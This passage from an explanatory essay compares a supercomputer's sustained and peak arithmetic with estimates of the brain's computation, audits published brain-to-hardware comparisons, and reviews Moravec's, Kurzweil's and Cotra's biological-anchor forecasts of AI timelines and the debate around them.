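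The human-scale models also do very little that resembles behaviour. CerebroSim simulates a brain at rest, with random background input instead of sensory input. To show that it works, Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels in a normal and an epileptic version. As they expected, the epileptic version fired more irregularly and in clusters. They also acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and functional brain scans, which they hope better models of blood flow will resolve.

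Lu and colleagues also fitted the Digital Brain to scans of a person doing a visual task. They adjusted a smaller network of 200 million neurons until its activity followed the scans, then used the resulting statistical settings for the full model. The correlation between the simulated and real signals was above 0.65. This shows that the model can follow a brain's activity at the scale of voxels. It is weaker evidence that the model processes visual information as a person does, because the fitting procedure was designed to make the signals agree.

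*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a much smaller simulation, BAAIWorm, which links a detailed model of part of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated body and surroundings. The worm's movements change what it senses, which affects how it moves next. None of the human-scale runs had a loop like this, so their size doesn't indicate whether they could perform a human task.

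### What the builders want them for

The people who build these models mostly want to study brains, and few claim to have made something that thinks. Feng and colleagues hope to change one part of a simulated brain at a time to investigate epilepsy and degenerative diseases, and eventually to screen drugs. Dueweke lists similar uses for the simulated mouse cortex, such as watching how a seizure spreads. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of that project's leaders, called it "only the first step".

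They also argue that a simulation's size matters scientifically. Diesmann told New Scientist that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones". If so, a scaled-down model could give the wrong answer about a full-sized brain. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* (2024) presents large open models as tools for studying such networks. On this view, a simulation without learning or measured wiring can still be useful for questions that do not depend on them.

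The computing time each run takes limits this kind of research. A scientist who doesn't know the right values for a model has to run it many times with different ones. Repeating CerebroSim's 2,900-second run with 100 sets of values would occupy four-fifths of LineShine for more than three days. Smaller models can be slow too. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex that takes about six days to simulate ten minutes of activity, or about 860 times as long as the activity itself. The review recommends simplified models, which follow the average activity of groups of neurons, for work that needs many repetitions or has to fit an individual patient.

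## Carrying out the comparison and using it in AI forecasts

LineShine has a theoretical peak of 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 10^18.4. A program that uses 1% of the peak sustains about 10^16.4 FLOP/s, and one that uses 40% sustains about 10^18. The table shows these rates divided by five estimates of the brain's computation. The first three are the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's range for task performance. The last two are Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for simulating a spiking network and for simulating the currents and voltages inside each cell.

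| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Brains at peak | Brains at 40% | Brains at 1% | Utilisation needed to equal one brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 270,000 | 110,000 | 2,700 | 0.0004% |
| 10^15 | 2,700 | 1,100 | 27 | 0.04% |
| 10^17 | 27 | 11 | 0.27 | 3.7% |
| 10^18 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.03 | 37% |
| 10^22 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.000003 | Impossible |

Using sustained performance instead of peak changes whether a machine reaches one brain only when the brain estimate lies between the two rates. At 1% utilisation, LineShine falls short of the 10^17 and 10^18 estimates, both of which it reaches at peak. It still reaches 10^15, and would do so even at a twentieth of that utilisation, but it falls short of 10^22 even at peak. At 40% utilisation, the result is the same as at peak for all five estimates.

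At 1% utilisation, the discount matters for brain estimates between 2.7 × 10^16 and 2.7 × 10^18. Carlsmith's range covers four orders of magnitude, and only the top seventh of it, on a logarithmic scale, overlaps with that interval. For the rest of his range, the choice of brain estimate matters far more than utilisation. Anyone who publishes a number of brains still has to apply the discount, since it can reduce 2,700 brains to 27.

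The same rule applies to other machines. In 2020, Carlsmith observed that existing computers, up to Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, covered the estimates he found most plausible. At its HPCG rate of 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, Fugaku still exceeds 10^15 but falls short of 10^17.

### Which discount to use

The discount from peak to sustained performance should depend on the software that would perform the brain's functions. If that software resembles a spiking simulation, about 1% of peak is reasonable, since CerebroSim ran at 1.1%. If it resembles a large neural network, tens of per cent is more realistic, because developers train language models at 23–46% of peak.

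That higher figure applies to training a model or running many copies of it at once. A single copy answering one user in real time stays below 1%. For the larger jobs, 40% of the FP64 peak is a conservative figure, because neural networks can use lower precision and LineShine's HPL-MxP score is nearly three times its FP64 peak.

The percentage of peak performance used in the comparison must be for the same kind of program as the brain estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^18 FLOPS is for a spiking network, so the comparison should use 1% of LineShine's peak, which is too low by a factor of 37. Using 40% of peak would give 1.1 brains, but no known spiking simulation runs close to 40% of peak.

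If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain's task performance, LineShine can sustain the arithmetic of about 27 brains when running software like a spiking simulation, or about 1,100 when running software like a neural network in training. Across Carlsmith's full range of estimates, the first figure ranges from 0.27 to 2,700.

### Discounting twice

Some estimates of the brain's computation already include a computer's inefficiency, so reducing the machine's peak performance for the same reason counts it twice and makes the machine look too weak. Carlsmith's estimates don't include it, so the machine's peak performance should be reduced once before the comparison.

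AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* instead converts an estimate of the brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which it follows links in a graph, into FLOP/s. The eight supercomputers it examined typically followed 1.9 billion links per second for each teraFLOP/s of rated speed. Dividing the brain's estimated 18–640 trillion TEPS by that ratio gives 0.9 × 10^16 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the rated speed a supercomputer would need to follow links as fast as a brain. Because that rating includes the time the computer spends waiting for data, it doesn't measure how much arithmetic the brain's work requires.

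LineShine's HPL score is between 6.5 and 240 times this estimate. Using 1% of LineShine's peak performance instead would give a ratio between 0.08 and 3, but it would count the same delays twice.

The conversion is out of date even without the second discount. LineShine probably scores between 204 and 410 trillion TEPS, which would be at most a tenth as many TEPS per teraFLOP/s as the eight older machines. Comparing the machine and the brain directly in TEPS, without converting to FLOP/s, makes LineShine equivalent to between 0.3 and 23 brains.

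The difference between peak and sustained performance also matters for estimates based on measured programs. Suppose a program does some part of the brain's work on a computer with a peak of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s and uses 25% of that peak. The work takes 10^14 FLOP/s, which should be compared with another machine's sustained rate. Comparing 4 × 10^14 with that sustained rate would make the second machine look four times weaker than it is.

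### Auditing a published claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, made a checkable comparison in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is an imaginary dialogue about forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. In it, Kurzweil says that matching a human brain takes 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and a footnote to the figure reads "Two TPU v4 pods." A TPU v4 pod is a Google computer made of 4,096 AI chips, and each pod is exascale in 16-bit arithmetic. The seven steps for checking a comparison give the following results:

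1. Rate the machine. Google rates each chip at 275 teraFLOP/s, so two pods have a peak of 2.25 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is about 110 times Kurzweil's figure. The essay also contradicts itself, because another footnote equates ten pods with 10^19 operations per second, which makes two pods 2 × 10^18.
2. Discount the peak. Google trained PaLM on chips of this type at 46% utilisation. At that rate, two pods sustain about 10^18 FLOP/s, or 52 of Kurzweil's brains.
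3. Match precision. The rating is for BF16, which suits a neural network. It should not be set beside LineShine's FP64 peak, although the two numbers look similar.
4. Choose a brain estimate. Kurzweil's figure assumes near-maximum firing rates, so it belongs with the pods' peak and not their sustained rate. The 110 is therefore a fairer result than the 52.
5. Match units. Kurzweil allowed one calculation per synaptic event. Against the common estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, which allows ten at the average firing rate, two pods sustain enough for about 1,000 brains.
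6. Test against simulations. At the 1% typical of spiking simulations, two pods would sustain 2.25 × 10^16 FLOP/s, almost exactly Kurzweil's figure. The chips' combined memory of about 260 terabytes could hold 10^14 synapses at one byte each, but not at the eight bytes a simulation might need.
7. Conclude. Two pods have about 110 times the raw arithmetic that Kurzweil thought a brain needs. The footnote is too low by a factor of about 100.

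The match at 1% looks like a coincidence, since the essay doesn't mention utilisation. A second footnote has a similar mistake. It gives 2008 as the year supercomputers reached 10^13 operations per second, but the Earth Simulator had passed that speed by 2002. Neither mistake weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because he thinks such comparisons are almost no help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

### Dating AI by hardware parity

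Moravec and Kurzweil both used estimates of the brain's computation to forecast dates by asking when an affordable computer would match them. Moravec used 10^13 instructions per second in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, and raised the figure to 10^14 in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). In the 1998 paper, he expected machines of that speed to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, a price at which they could compete with human labour.

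Moravec tied AI to hardware because programs had become more capable as researchers got faster computers. A computer that executed a million instructions per second could track a white line in a video, and one a hundred times faster could follow a road. Programs that read printed text became good around the time ordinary computers reached ten million instructions per second. Carlsmith's report quotes Moravec as calling computer power "the pacing factor for AI".

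Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022 for about $1,600, is rated at 83 teraFLOP/s in FP32, close to his figure. Kurzweil's forecast was less accurate. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2023, about 400 times what the card offers per $1,000. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass as human in conversation in 2029, which left time for software to catch up.

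Supercomputers in 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's brain estimate, but he thought nobody would use them for AI. He saw no reason to devote a scarce machine worth $20 million to building a single artificial person, since real people were plentiful and cheap. Contrary to his expectation, companies have since built some of the world's largest computers for AI. In the same paper, Moravec predicted that a program's makers would train it once on large computers "at the factory" and then copy it into many cheaper machines. This can make a supercomputer worth buying, because a company can spread its cost over millions of users.

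Sandberg and Bostrom gave dates for each level of brain simulation. According to AI Impacts, they expected supercomputers to reach 10^18 FLOP/s by 2019, 10^22 by 2033 and 10^25 by 2044. Frontier passed 10^18 on HPL in 2022, only three years late. The 2033 and 2044 dates look much too early, because the top HPL score took four years to double, from Frontier's first result to LineShine's. At that pace, a supercomputer would reach 10^22 in about 2075.

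### Running a brain and training one

Before a computer can run a program as capable as a brain, somebody has to train one, and training takes a total number of operations rather than a rate. The simplest brain-based estimate of that total multiplies the brain's rate by the time a person takes to grow up and learn:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 FLOP

LineShine would need 11 days to perform 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation and about 14 months at 1%.

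AI developers passed this total in 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM. Leading developers rarely publish training totals for their newest models, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates for the three most recent OpenAI models in the table. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 are calculated from their published sizes and amounts of training data.

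| Model or training run | Year | Training FLOP | Human lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Llama 3, largest model | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | More than 10^26 | More than 100 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 50 |
| 100,000 H100 GPUs for 100 days at 35% utilisation | Possible since 2024 | 3 × 10^26 | 300 |

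The last row is a reasonable guide to the scale of the largest training runs in 2026, and some may be several times bigger.

By this measure, the leading models have used far more computation in training than a person does while growing up. They also learn from far more data. A person reading four tokens per second without a break would need more than 100,000 years to get through DeepSeek-V3's training text. PaLM was trained with more computation than the brain's lifetime total but was far less capable than an adult, so 10^24 FLOP was not enough to match an adult with the methods of 2022. Carlsmith's range for the brain gives a lifetime total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and the largest known models have reached the top of that range.

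### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built a forecast around training. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report took its brain figure from Carlsmith's work and used it in several different ways, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI's summary gives these medians and weights:

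| Anchor | What it assumes training takes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
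| Genome | Training a network with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes during training to measure whether a change has improved the model.

The lifetime anchor's median is 10,000 times the simple product of 10^24. Cotra adjusted it upwards partly because engineers' early designs are usually less efficient than nature's. She also thought a low figure implied a substantial chance that models from around 2020 were already transformative, which they were not.

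Cotra then used trends in spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when a developer could afford each total. Her median year was 2052. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said that her model's estimates of the training requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

She included utilisation in the price of computing. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she assumed that a training run would use about a third of the hardware's peak performance. This was a good assumption, since utilisation was 35% for both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. She was also right to apply the discount to the price, because the anchors are counts of operations performed, and a buyer pays for the hardware whether or not it is in use.

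Utilisation has little effect on the forecast date because computing power grows quickly. If the effective computing power available for training grows 3.6-fold each year, assuming 1% utilisation instead of a third delays the date by only 2.7 years. Raising the brain estimate from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s delays the lifetime anchor's date by about seven years. It delays the neural network anchors' dates more, because a bigger network also needs more training data.

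### Do brain anchors say anything about timing?

Yudkowsky argued that such comparisons provide almost no information about when AGI will arrive. In his view, that depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they know very little about the other two, and not knowing either one is enough to ruin the forecast. The brain is one example of how much computing power a mind took when evolution built it, using methods very different from an engineer's.

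He compared the anchors to a forecast based on energy. The brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thought they would use computation just as differently. He also expected the anchors to be too high, because researchers keep finding methods that need less computation and rarely forget them.

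Defenders of the anchors reply that they give a rough upper limit, not a precise date. Training one enormous model is a brute-force method, so by the time it is affordable, somebody may well have found a cheaper one. Yudkowsky answered that a method sets an upper limit only if it works. He suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design would stop helping around the level he expected of GPT-4.

AI progress is evidence against his view on that point. By December 2026, the strongest models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they are still neural networks trained with enormous amounts of computation. His energy analogy also looks too strong. Language models have improved fairly predictably as developers increased training FLOP, so computation is a much better guide to ability than power consumption.

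Yudkowsky was closer than Cotra on timing. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, noted that Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did but gave few numbers. Four years later, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander wrote that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He traced most of the error to the estimate of algorithmic efficiency. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version of her model, expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency has about tripled each year. Effective computing power therefore grew 10.7-fold each year instead of 3.6-fold.

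Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks.

The medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, is 10^11 times GPT-3's training total. Closing that gap takes about 20 years at 3.6-fold annual growth but just under 11 at 10.7-fold, which gives a date of 2031. Alexander reports that a full rerun of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth figures gave a similar date for AGI, 2030. He concludes that the anchors were reasonable and that a single bad input made the forecast date wrong.

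This is a better defense of the structure of Cotra's model than of the brain figure. The input that failed was the rate at which knowledge reduces the need for computation, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could forecast. He had tested Cotra's rate against history, pointing out that it implied researchers with 2006 methods could have built a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power, which he found absurd. The 2030 result also cannot yet count as a success, because it matches current opinion rather than an event.

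*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues more broadly against the method. Multiplying several rough guesses can work well because their errors partly cancel. If five guesses are each off by about a factor of two, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But a single quantity that nobody understands can be wrong by any amount, and averaging several anchors does not help if the reasoning behind them is unsound. The essay uses the evolution anchor as its example because over 90% of the anchor's total comes from nematode worms. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

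The essay's better point is that the anchors leave out some computation. GPT-5 used only two or three times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had increased it about a hundredfold. Part of the improvement came from letting models reason at length before they answer, which shifts computation from training models to running them. Cotra's model counts only training computation, so it can miss this kind of progress.

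Late-2026 models also allow a rough check of the anchors. Cotra stated her totals in terms of 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have improved threefold each year since then, a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the lifetime anchor and roughly 500 times smaller than the short-horizon one. Training compute has therefore passed the lifetime anchor's median without a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This supports the low weight she gave that anchor, although economic effects could lag behind what the models can do.

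The larger anchors are harder to judge. Alexander argues that AI's progress on longer tasks rules out a horizon of seconds, but Cotra's horizon measures how long it takes to get useful feedback during training, not the length of a task. Language models get most of their training by predicting the next token, where feedback is immediate, yet they can finish tasks that take people hours. If anything, this favours the short-horizon anchor, which gives an earlier date than the average of all the anchors.
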